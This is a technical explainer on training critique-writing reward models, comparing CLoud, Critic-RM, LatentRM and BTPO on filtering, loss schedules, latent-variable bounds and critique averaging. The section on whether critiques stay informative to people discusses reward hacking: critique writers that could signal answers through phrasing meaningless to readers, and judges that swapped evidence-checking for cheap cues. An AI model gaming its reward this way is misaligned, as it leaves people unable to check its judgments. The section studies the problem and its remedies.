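Averaging ten marks makes the filter less random. Suppose the difference between the marks of the chosen and rejected responses has a standard deviation of 2 points when each response gets one critique. With ten critiques of each, the standard deviation of the average difference is 2/√10, or about 0.63. If the model marks the chosen response a full point higher on average, a normal approximation gives the pair a 94 percent chance of passing, up from 69 percent with one critique of each. If the model marks the rejected response half a point higher on average, the chance of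 passing falls from 40 percent to 21 percent. More samples therefore show more reliably whether the model's average marks match the label, but they can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Refining the critiques that remain

Yu and colleagues then use the same model to improve the critiques within each surviving pair. In the ranking version, the model rates each critique's quality from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two. In the summarizing version, it reads all ten critiques and writes one combined critique. Shuffling the ten and repeating the request produces another combined critique.

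Summarizing tends to keep points that appear in several critiques, so it can remove an isolated error but will probably keep a mistake that most of them share. Ranking leaves the original text unchanged and depends on the model's ability to recognize a good critique. On RewardBench, ranking scored 90.5 percent and summarizing 89.6 percent, with ranking's largest advantage on Chat Hard. Summarizing did slightly better on two other tests, a set of question-answering preferences and a set built from Reddit votes. These differences are small and come from one 70B model, so they give little reason to prefer either method in general.

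### Writing first, scoring last

Critic-RM combines its two losses with a weight that changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda(t)\,\ell_c + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_r$$

Here ℓ<sub>c</sub> is the language-modeling loss, averaged over the critiques kept for each response, and ℓ<sub>r</sub> is the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques in the input. Yu and colleagues arrive at this pair of losses by treating the critique as a hidden variable between the response and the preference. If training lasts E epochs of T steps each, the weight at step t is

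$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & 0 < t \le (E-1)T \\[4pt] 1 - \beta\,\dfrac{t-(E-1)T}{T} & (E-1)T < t \le ET \end{cases}$$

Yu and colleagues trained for two epochs with β = 0.9. In the first epoch, λ stays at 1, so the network learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ falls linearly to 0.1, which raises the weight on the scoring loss from 0 to 0.9. The scoring head is therefore trained on the preference data for only one epoch.

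The two tasks are trained in this order because repeated passes over the data affect them differently. Each response has two critiques with hundreds of tokens to predict, so a second pass can still help. A preference pair contains only one choice between two responses, and a network with billions of weights can memorize which response won. After that, the training loss keeps falling but scores on new pairs don't improve.

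Large developers have run into this problem with plain scalar models. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance when reward models trained on the same data a second time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a single epoch gave the best results for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. But extra epochs don't always hurt. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy on held-out data had not dropped much even after five epochs, and Ankner and colleagues' plain 8B model did best with two. How soon a model overfits probably depends on its size, the data and the learning rate.

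Sharing one network between writing and scoring makes the problem harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes several failed attempts to use a single network as both the reward model and the language model being trained. With at most 60,000 examples for the reward and two million for the writing, maintaining both skills required many passes over the reward data, and the reward model overfitted. Critic-RM has a much milder imbalance, which its schedule addresses by delaying the scoring loss.

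Yu and colleagues compared the schedule with a constant weight and with the reverse order (scoring first, then critique writing). Both alternatives gave lower accuracy on RewardBench. Overfitting is one possible explanation, but there are others. In the reverse order, critique training changes the hidden states after the scoring head has been trained on them. With a constant weight over two epochs, the head trains on each pair twice, so that comparison changes both the order of training and the amount of repetition.

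They also varied the number of epochs, always applying the scoring loss only in the last one. Two epochs worked better than one, and a third brought no further gain. With only one epoch, the model never trains on critique writing alone.

Removing the pair filter lowered accuracy, most of all on Chat Hard, and skipping the refinement step lowered it too. Dropping a pair removes its critiques from the writer's training and its label from the head's training, so the filter's benefit may come from better critiques or simply from fewer wrong labels. Training one plain scalar model on the filtered pairs and another on the unfiltered pairs would help to separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues say that their plain baseline used the same preference pairs as Critic-RM, but they do not specify whether they filtered those pairs first.

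### What the filter throws away

The filter drops a pair whenever the model's average judgment contradicts the label. This does no harm when the label is wrong, but when the label is right and the model has misjudged a difficult comparison, training loses an example of what the model has yet to learn.

In Yu and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, used as a text-verdict judge, picks the right response in 97.2 percent of RewardBench's Chat pairs but only 70.2 percent of its Chat Hard pairs. If its marks are about as accurate as its verdicts, the filter would discard nearly 30 percent of correctly labeled pairs of the Chat Hard kind and hardly any easy ones, leaving a dataset that is easier than the original.

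Checks against human judgment confirm that a single reward model is an unreliable filter for labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that kept a label if it matched a reward model's scores and reversed it otherwise. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the filter, people agreed with 69 percent of the kept labels but only 57 percent of the reversed ones, so many of the reversed labels had probably been right originally. When the filter combined two reward models, people agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the reversed ones.

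The effect of filtering also varies by dataset. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair and removed the pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model directly on the remaining pairs and had a separate reward model rate its responses. The average rating rose from 6.32 to 6.93 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but fell from 6.51 to 5.66 on HelpSteer2, which covers general helpfulness. Critic-RM's training data include both datasets. Removing pairs by a majority vote of six reward models raised the average rating on all four datasets that Yeh and Li tried. This is only indirect evidence about Critic-RM, because the experiment measured language models, not reward models. It does suggest that several different models filter better than one, and Critic-RM's ten marks all come from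 the same model.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a reward model for creative and other writing that also trains on filtered critiques, but with a stricter filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each of 1,000 pairs twice, once with the responses in each order, and the filter kept only the 500 pairs for which both judgments matched the label. Claude gave the higher score to whichever response came first about 60 percent of the time, so the filter removed some pairs because of response order rather than any fault in the pair.

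Other researchers select data in nearly the opposite way. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes training on the pairs whose two responses receive the closest scores from an existing model, on the grounds that these borderline cases teach the most. For LatentRM, Lee and colleagues discarded the easiest 40 percent of their 80,000 prompts. To identify them, they trained small networks to rank responses from simple measurements of the text and found the examples that these networks predicted best. They reasoned that an example that can be ranked correctly from such crude features is likely to teach a reward model to rely on surface patterns. A pair can pass both their filter and Critic-RM's, because a 70B model may easily detect a difference that these features don't capture.

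Filtering helped Critic-RM most on Chat Hard, so its benefit apparently outweighed the loss of some hard pairs, at least for that model and those data. A wrong critique of a hard pair is a bad example for the critique writer, and it may do more harm than the correct label does good. Some later recipes for text-verdict models fine-tune on critiques that agree with the labels and save the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, so the hard pairs aren't lost. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on judging stories, uses the pairs its filter rejected as the first reinforcement-learning data. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly uses examples the model already judges correctly for fine-tuning and harder ones for reinforcement learning.

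*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a more careful selection method that still has this weakness. It collects eight judgments of each example from two models and compares them on the quality of their reasoning as well as their verdicts, but it discards the example if all eight verdicts are wrong.

### How the two recipes compare

| | CLoud | Critic-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3 base, 8B and 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
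| Preference labels | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Mostly people, plus synthetic pairs |
| Source of the first critiques | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | The starting model |
| Critiques the head reads in training | One per response, from the fine-tuned model | Selected or combined from ten, written before training |
| Pairs dropped for disagreeing with the label | None | All |
| Weight on the critique loss | Constant | 1, then falling to 0.1 |
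| Passes through the data for the head | One | One |

CLoud assumes that a better critic is available and that its judgments are worth copying. The smaller model may learn the teacher's phrasing but not its ability to find errors, as the 8B model's critique of the reciprocal problem suggests. The training loss can't reveal this failure because it measures how closely the model's critiques match the teacher's, not whether they are correct.

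Critic-RM requires a starting model that can already judge most of the training pairs correctly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and tested only one model, with 70 billion parameters. A much smaller model would disagree with more of the labels, and so lose more of the data, and would be worse at judging which critiques to keep. Zhang and colleagues saw a related limit when small multimodal models answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Sometimes all eight sampled answers were wrong, leaving none worth selecting.

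Critic-RM doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, but it still takes a lot of computation. It generates twenty critiques per pair with a 70B model, while CLoud generates two with the 405B teacher. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so for critiques of equal length, Critic-RM's first round takes about 1.7 times as much computation (20 × 70 against 2 × 405). Ranking the critiques adds another twenty calls per pair.

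Critic-RM's filter may also bring back some of the mismatch that CLoud's second step removes. In every pair used to train its head, the model's average mark agrees with the label. On new pairs the model will often be wrong, and its critiques are not filtered. The head may therefore learn to rely too heavily on critiques, for the same reason as a head trained on a teacher's critiques. CLoud keeps pairs with misleading critiques, so its head can learn to give critiques less weight. Yu and colleagues' ablations do not test for this effect.

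If the effect exists, it did not stop Critic-RM from outscoring CLoud on RewardBench. The Critic-RM paper retrained CLoud with the same 70B starting model and preference data, and CLoud scored 87.6 percent, two to three points below the two versions of Critic-RM. The recipes differ in filtering, refinement and schedule as well as in the source of the critiques, so the result does not show that self-written critiques are better than a teacher's.

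Both recipes also train the head on a fixed set of critiques. Lee and colleagues point out that training changes the network, so the critiques it would write drift away from those in the dataset, even if it wrote the originals itself. CLoud's single epoch, low learning rate and language-modeling term should keep this drift small. Writing new critiques throughout training would remove most of it but take much more compute. Even then, a critique writer trained only to imitate would get no signal about whether its critiques made the score more accurate.

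## Training the critique to improve the score

CLoud and Critic-RM train the critique writer only to imitate stored text, so it isn't rewarded for helping the scoring head. The preference loss depends on the quality of the scores, but it treats the critiques as fixed input, so it doesn't show how to make them more useful. Lee and colleagues add that imitation recipes rely on ad hoc steps, such as filtering or calling a stronger model, whose effect on the score is largely unknown. *R-Align* (2026) describes a similar gap in text-verdict models, where the training labels cover the final decision but not the reasoning.

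The alternative is to reward the writer for critiques that make the score more accurate. Two recent methods do this, and both start from the probability that the writer and scorer together assign to a recorded preference.

### The critique as an unobserved variable

In statistical terms the critique is a latent variable, a step between the input and the outcome that preference data don't show. Let ℓ be the recorded preference or ranking, x the prompt, y all the responses to it and c the critique text. The writer, with weights θ, produces c with probability p<sub>θ</sub>(c | x, y). The scorer, with weights φ, computes scores from the prompt, responses and critique, and the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce formula turns them into a probability p<sub>φ</sub>(ℓ | x, y, c). The model's overall probability for the recorded preference is the average over every critique it might write:

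$$p(\ell \mid x,y) = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid x,y)\,p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big]$$

Maximum-likelihood training would raise the logarithm of this average. The sum covers every possible text, so no program can compute it, and the logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average. Jensen's inequality offers a way around the problem. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

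$$\log \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity of interest, and even a single sampled critique gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Suppose the writer produces two critiques with equal probability. The scorer gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.9 with the first critique and 0.6 with the second. The average is 0.75, so the true value is log 0.75 = −0.288. The bound is the average of log 0.9 = −0.105 and log 0.6 = −0.511, which is −0.308. The gap is small here, but it grows when the critiques lead to very different scores. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the true value would be −0.69 and the bound −2.31.

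Training on the bound therefore penalizes an occasional very bad critique more heavily than maximum likelihood would. This suits a model that uses one critique for each score, because the bound equals that model's average log-likelihood.

A more general bound lets the critiques come from some other distribution q, which may even depend on the recorded preference:

$$\log p(\ell \mid x,y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[\log p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta(c \mid x,y)\big)$$

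The best q would favor critiques that explain the recorded preference, but learning it would require a second language model that sees that preference. Lee and colleagues decided against this because it would take more compute and the second model might invent a spurious justification for any label. They instead set q equal to the critique writer's distribution, which makes the Kullback-Leibler term zero and leaves the simple bound.

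### Critic-RM's bound with fixed critiques

Yu and colleagues derived Critic-RM's two losses from a bound of the same kind. They assume an ideal distribution p* of good critiques and let q be the writer, so the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[-\log p(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p^{*}\big)$$

In this form, the first term would reward the writer for critiques that help the scorer, and the second would keep its critiques close to good ones. The training program, however, omits the reward. Since p* is unknown, Yu and colleagues replace it with a uniform distribution over the filtered critiques. They then reverse the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the original direction can make a writer collapse onto a few outputs. Apart from a constant, the reversed divergence is the ordinary language-modeling loss on the filtered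 critiques.

The scoring loss uses the same stored critiques instead of new samples from the writer. It is still a valid Jensen bound, but for a model that draws its critiques from the stored set. After training, the writer generates the critiques, and neither loss has measured whether those critiques improve the score.

### How LatentRM trains both networks

Lee and colleagues' LatentRM, from July 2026, keeps the expectation over the writer's own critiques and draws new ones for every update, which also removes the mismatch that affects stored critiques. One update works as follows for each prompt in a batch:

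1. The writer samples eight critiques, each covering the whole list of responses.
2. The scorer reads each critique together with the prompt and the responses, and gives every response a score.
3. The Plackett-Luce formula converts each set of scores into a probability for the recorded ranking. The logarithm of that probability is the critique's reward.
4. The program subtracts the mean reward of the eight critiques from each reward. The result is the critique's advantage.
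5. Both networks change. The scorer learns to give the recorded ranking a higher probability with all eight critiques, and the writer learns to make critiques with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The two updates follow the gradients of the bound:

$$\nabla_\varphi = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\varphi \log p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\big]$$

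$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\varphi(\ell \mid x,y,c)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x,y)\big]$$

The first is ordinary supervised learning. The second is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method used when the gradient can't pass through sampled words. It uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p to turn the gradient of an average into an average that can be estimated by sampling.

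In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the rewards are −0.105 and −0.511, with a mean of −0.308. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of about +0.20 and −0.20, so the update makes the first critique more likely and the second less likely. Without the subtraction, the update would push down the probability of both critiques, the second more strongly, because both rewards are negative. Subtracting the mean removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update, but it makes the average step one-eighth smaller because each critique's own reward is part of the mean.

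Both critiques in the example lead to the correct order. A reward for correctness alone would be the same for both, so the critique writer would learn nothing from the difference between them. The log-likelihood also gives a higher reward to the critique that raises the scorer's probability for the correct order more.

The logarithm matters for long lists. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared rewards for training a model's reasoning toward a known reference answer. The plain probability of that answer worked about as well as its logarithm on short mathematical answers, but it gave almost no signal on long answers, whose probability is tiny. Rankings have the same problem. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so a scorer with no information gives the right one a probability of about 0.000025. A critique that doubles this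 probability raises it by only 0.000025, but raises its logarithm by 0.69.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, which tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. A sample's advantage is then the log of the group's average probability minus the same quantity computed without that sample. In the two-critique example, the critique with probability 0.9 gets log 0.75 − log 0.6 = +0.22, and the one with probability 0.6 gets log 0.75 − log 0.9 = −0.18. LatentRM uses the simpler bound.

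Lee and colleagues trained for one pass over about 43,000 prompts in batches of 128, or roughly 340 updates and 350,000 critiques. A critique that breaks the required format gets an advantage 1 below the lowest among the valid critiques, a heavy penalty compared with advantages of a few tenths. The scoring head starts with random weights, so the first rewards carry little information about the critiques, but joint training was stable even without training the scorer first.

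### LatentRM and MultitaskRM

To test whether the new reward matters, Lee and colleagues built MultitaskRM, which has the same architecture, training data and Plackett-Luce loss for the scorer. MultitaskRM instead rewards the writer with Kendall's tau between the marks in its own text and the recorded ranking. This trains the writer to give accurate marks, and any benefit to the scorer is a by-product.

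| Test | MultitaskRM | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, average accuracy | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| RM-Bench, safety prompts | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| PPE Correctness, average accuracy | 71.9% | 72.1% |
| All held-out prompts, Kendall's tau | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Held-out WildGuard safety prompts, Kendall's tau | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Held-out WildGuard safety prompts, mean log-likelihood | −0.142 | −0.199 |

LatentRM's small lead on RM-Bench holds in all four subject areas and at all three levels of difficulty. On PPE Correctness, the scores hardly differ. LatentRM leads by at most 0.7 points on four of the five parts and trails by 0.9 on the fifth, exact instructions. With about 12,800 pairs, each average has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, twice the overall gap.

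LatentRM did worse than MultitaskRM on held-out data from WildGuard, a safety dataset that supplied a tenth of the training prompts. Tau dropped from 0.875 to 0.850, which amounts to about six more errors on the 480 held-out pairs. The log-likelihoods show a clearer loss, even though LatentRM is trained to raise log-likelihood. The typical probability given to the recorded preference was 0.87 with MultitaskRM and 0.82 with LatentRM. LatentRM isn't weaker on safety in general, because it leads on RM-Bench's safety prompts.

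Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM concentrates on general conversation and mathematics, which make up 70 percent of its training data. MultitaskRM trained on the same mixture, so the mixture alone can't explain the difference. The scale of the rewards may also contribute. Kendall's tau always lies between −1 and 1, while the log-likelihood of a ranking can vary much more for a long list than for a pair. Conversation and mathematics prompts have up to eight responses, while safety prompts have only two, so the longer lists may dominate the writer's updates.

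All these figures come from one run of each method, with one random seed and a 4-billion-parameter starting model. A second run could plausibly shift the averages by as much as the gaps between them. The methods may also differ in more than the reward. Lee and colleagues list, for the baselines only, a penalty that keeps the writer close to its starting point, and LatentRM's published algorithm has no such penalty. Some of LatentRM's lead could come from its writer being freer to change during training.

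The comparison doesn't test the original complaint about imitation either, because MultitaskRM also trains its critique writer with reinforcement learning. A direct test would train CLoud or Critic-RM from the same starting model on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues cite a PPE Correctness score of 62.4 percent for CLoud, but that version used an older 27-billion-parameter model and different data.

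### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its method, BTPO, also treats the critique as a latent variable, but trains a text-verdict model with no scoring head. The model writes a critique of one response and then, like GenRM, scores the response by the probability of answering "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?"

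That probability serves directly as the response's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let s<sub>c</sub> be the probability of "Yes" after a critique of the chosen response, s<sub>r</sub> the same for the rejected response, and a bar the average over critiques. The model's preference probability is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{\bar{s}_c}{\bar{s}_c + \bar{s}_r}$$

BTPO thus averages each response's strength over its critiques before comparing the responses, while LatentRM's likelihood compares the responses first and then averages. The order can change the preference probability substantially. Suppose two equally likely critiques of the chosen response give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and every critique of the rejected response gives 0.2. The average strengths are 0.5 and 0.2, so BTPO's preference probability is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. LatentRM's is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 with one critique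 and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 with the other, which average to 0.58.

BTPO's objective also rules out the Jensen bound. The logarithm of the ratio is log s̄<sub>c</sub> − log(s̄<sub>c</sub> + s̄<sub>r</sub>). Moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound on the first part, but the minus sign turns the same step into an upper bound on the second. The combination is neither, so raising it need not raise the likelihood. Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient of the likelihood itself instead:

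$$\nabla \log P = \frac{\bar{s}_r}{\bar{s}_c + \bar{s}_r}\,\big(\nabla \log \bar{s}_c - \nabla \log \bar{s}_r\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome, 0.29 in the example. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has the same factor. The remaining gradients come from n sampled critiques c<sub>i</sub> of each response:

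$$\nabla \log \bar{s} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\nabla \log s_i + \nabla \log p(c_i \mid x,y)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the probability of "Yes" after critique c<sub>i</sub>. In the example, the critiques of the chosen response have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so training mostly reinforces the favorable one. For the rejected response the sign is negative, so training suppresses the critiques that led to "Yes." The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of critiques grows, but it is somewhat biased with the four per response that Feng and colleagues used. LatentRM's estimate has the right direction on average with two or more critiques, but it follows the gradient of a bound.

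Feng and colleagues compared several methods, all starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One method was to train a Bradley-Terry scorer on responses together with fixed critiques that the starting model had written before any training. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
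| Scorer with fixed critiques | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

Fixed critiques added at most 0.9 points to the plain scalar model's accuracy, while BTPO's trained critiques added 1.3 to 4.4. This is the most direct evidence that training critiques to improve the score helps more than merely supplying them. But BTPO also replaces the scoring head with the probability of "Yes," so the gain may not come from the critiques alone. The fixed critiques were also produced without filtering or a teacher, which makes them a weaker baseline than Critic-RM or CLoud would be.

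BTPO beat the plain scalar model on all three tasks with each of four starting models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.4 to 2.7 on instruction following, and 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. With 784 to 1,000 test pairs per task, the smallest gains are within sampling error, but all twelve were positive. BTPO's much larger lead over text-verdict models trained with a right-or-wrong reward is less informative, because several of those models scored 50 percent, the value Feng and colleagues assigned to any score below chance. They attribute such results mainly to badly formatted output.

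Without its misalignment weight, BTPO scored 11 points lower on helpfulness and harmlessness and almost 20 points lower on mathematics. LatentRM needs no such weight because its advantages shrink once the scorer is nearly certain. If the scorer gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.99 after one critique and 0.96 after another, the two critiques get advantages of only ±0.015, compared with ±0.20 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that BTPO uses to update its critiques, divides advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which would make them ±1 in both cases. Without the misalignment weight, BTPO would therefore update about as strongly on pairs it has already learned as on those it hasn't.

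### Whether the critiques stay informative to people

Both methods reward a critique only for the resulting score, not for being true, complete or clear to a human reader. A vague or misleading critique therefore earns as much reward as a careful one if the scorer still produces the right score.

Earlier research on explanations ran into this problem. Lee and colleagues trace their approach to a 2016 method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, in which one network selects a few words from a text and a second network predicts a label from those words alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate predictions. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes how the first network could select a comma for one label and a period for the other. The second network would then predict accurately from selections that are worthless as explanations, a failure known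 as degeneration.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reported a milder form of this problem in beer reviews. When the selecting network first predicted the label and then chose 10 percent of the words, accuracy was 87.1 percent, up from 82.1 percent with the 2016 method, but the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86.1 to 68.4 percent. In one review that called a beer cloudy and gross, the network selected only "looks", the period before it, and two instances of "no". Adding a third network that predicted the label from the remaining words, and training the selector to make it fail, brought the overlap back to 85.7 percent, with an accuracy of 86.2 percent.

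LatentRM is less exposed to this failure in one respect, since its scorer also reads the full responses and doesn't depend entirely on the critique. Its writer also starts out producing normal prose and has to follow a format with criteria and evaluations. But a writer that can predict which response is better could still signal the answer through a pattern of phrasing that means nothing to a person. In the word-selection setting, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that, of several earlier remedies, the most effective was having the two networks share an encoder, the part that reads the text. LatentRM's writer and scorer start as copies of each other but are trained separately.

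Critiques could also become too short to be informative. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, rewarding reasoning by the log-likelihood of the reference answer shortened the reasoning at first in every setting. The length recovered on mathematics with checkable answers, but the reasoning stayed very short for long answers that no program can check. Rewards for length and penalties for drifting from the starting model preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. LatentRM's format requires some text for every response, but a few empty phrases would satisfy it. Lee and colleagues don't report how the length of LatentRM's critiques changed.

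Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of training makes a reward model's critiques more or less useful to people. Lee and colleagues infer from the performance of language models trained with LatentRM's scores that its reasoning is informative. Feng and colleagues judge the quality of their critiques by the resulting accuracy, and print two pairs as examples. The critiques are readable, but one, on a cappuccino recipe, lists missing instructions and a lack of detail under the heading of harmlessness.

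The closest measurement is of models that give their verdict as text and learn from a right-or-wrong reward. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split human annotators' reasons for their preferences into separate points. They asked each model for a verdict and a list of reasons, and a language model counted how many of the human points the list contained. The share of human points that the model recovered fell from 25.1 to 21.1 percent after training on verdicts alone, and from 23.9 to 16.8 percent on creative writing. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 percent of the total.

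The trained model had learned to choose the right response more often, but it gave people less help in checking the choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had replaced the laborious checking of evidence with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward. LatentRM's reward is finer-grained and reaches the critique writer through a separate scorer, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger. The measure also gives no credit for valid reasons that the annotators overlooked.

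Wang and colleagues reversed the decline by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons. The share of human points recovered rose to 37.2 percent, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On RM-Bench, their 30-billion-parameter model reached 87.1 percent accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent when it trained on verdicts alone. The method requires written reasons from people, which most preference datasets lack. Wang and colleagues took theirs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of LatentRM's five training sources, so researchers could test a similar reward on LatentRM without collecting new annotations.

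## Scoring with several critiques, and using the scores

A critique-conditioned reward model that samples its critiques can give the same response a different score each time. Critique averaging reduces this randomness. Ankner and colleagues sample n critiques of a response, score the response once with each, and take the mean:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y,\hat c_i)$$

### What averaging can correct

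Let μ be the average score over every critique the model might write of a response, and σ² the variance of the scores around μ. The model draws its critiques independently, so the mean of n scores has variance σ²/n. If r* is the score the response deserves, the expected squared error of the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r - r^*)^2\big] = (\mu - r^*)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Extra critiques reduce only σ²/n, the variance of the average score. Four critiques halve the standard deviation, and sixteen halve it again. The difference μ − r* is a bias, and it stays the same however many critiques the model writes. It can arise when the model makes the same mistake in most critiques, such as overlooking a wrong step in a proof. A bias does no harm if it shifts the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount, because only the difference between the scores matters.

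In this invented example, response A is better than response B.

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Response B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Response B, if every critique misses a serious error | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With only the first critique of each response, the model would rank B above A, 0.3 to 0.1, but the means put A ahead. In the last row, the missed error raises each of B's scores by 0.5, so B has the higher mean. Using only the second critiques would still rank A higher, 0.7 to 0.6, so averaging can remove the effect of a lucky draw as well as an unlucky one.

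The effect on accuracy follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that with one critique of each response, the better response's lead has mean Δ and standard deviation s. With n critiques of each, a normal approximation gives

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is half of s, the chance of the right order rises from 69 percent with one critique to 98 percent with sixteen. If Δ is negative, the chance falls as n grows, just as extra marks made Critic-RM's filter more likely to drop a pair that the model misjudged. If Δ is three times s, one critique already gives the right order 99.9 percent of the time, and averaging has almost nothing to correct. Averaging therefore pays off only where the choice of critique moves the score a good deal and the average critique favors the right response.

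### Measured gains from averaging

Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques of each RewardBench response, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They compared this with scoring from a single critique, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Averaging improved accuracy only in the Reasoning category, by up to 0.70 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Those gains are roughly ten and seven more correct pairs out of 1,431.

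They then grouped the 8B model's Reasoning pairs by the average number of sentences in the two responses, as a stand-in for the number of reasoning steps. With more critiques, accuracy rose consistently for pairs averaging one or two sentences, but for all the longer groups it declined after eight critiques.

The formula above allows for such a decline. Suppose Δ/s is 1 for half of the pairs and −0.1 for the other half. Accuracy is then 65.1 percent with one critique, 69.3 percent with eight and 67.2 percent with sixteen. With eight critiques the model already ranks nearly all of the first half correctly, so adding more mainly reduces how often it ranks the second half correctly by chance. Longer solutions would fit this pattern if the model's critiques tended to miss the decisive error. The sentence count is a crude measure, though, because the Reasoning category mixes mathematics with computer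 code. Code contains few sentences, so the short group may consist largely of programs.

Yu and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 critiques sampled at a temperature of 0.95 and found larger gains. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent with one critique and with 32.

| Category | CLoud, retrained | Critic-RM, summarizing | Critic-RM, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.0 → 98.0 | 98.0 → 97.5 | 97.5 → 97.2 |
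| Chat Hard | 75.6 → 75.2 | 77.0 → 77.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 |
| Reasoning | 87.6 → 89.3 | 88.9 → 91.6 | 90.6 → 91.6 |
| Safety | 89.0 → 91.5 | 94.5 → 95.9 | 94.1 → 95.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 90.5 | 90.5 → 91.0 |

Reasoning and Safety improved for all three models, while Chat and Chat Hard barely changed. The summarizing variant's Chat Hard score stayed the same, but the variant got four more pairs right in one set of adversarial instructions and four fewer in another. The ranking variant may have gained 0.9 points overall instead of the 0.5 shown in the table, because the paper's breakdown by subset implies a single-critique Reasoning score of about 89.2 percent instead of 90.6.

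Ankner and colleagues saw no gain on Safety. The difference may be due to Yu and colleagues' higher temperature, which makes the critiques vary more and so leaves more randomness to average out. But Yu and colleagues also used twice as many critiques and a different starting model, so the cause is uncertain.

Averaging takes a lot of computation to gain a point. At around 400 tokens per critique, 32 critiques come to nearly 13,000 tokens for each response. Generating them in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. Even with 32 critiques, the retrained CLoud scored below both versions of Critic-RM with one critique, so changing the training recipe raised the score more than averaging did.

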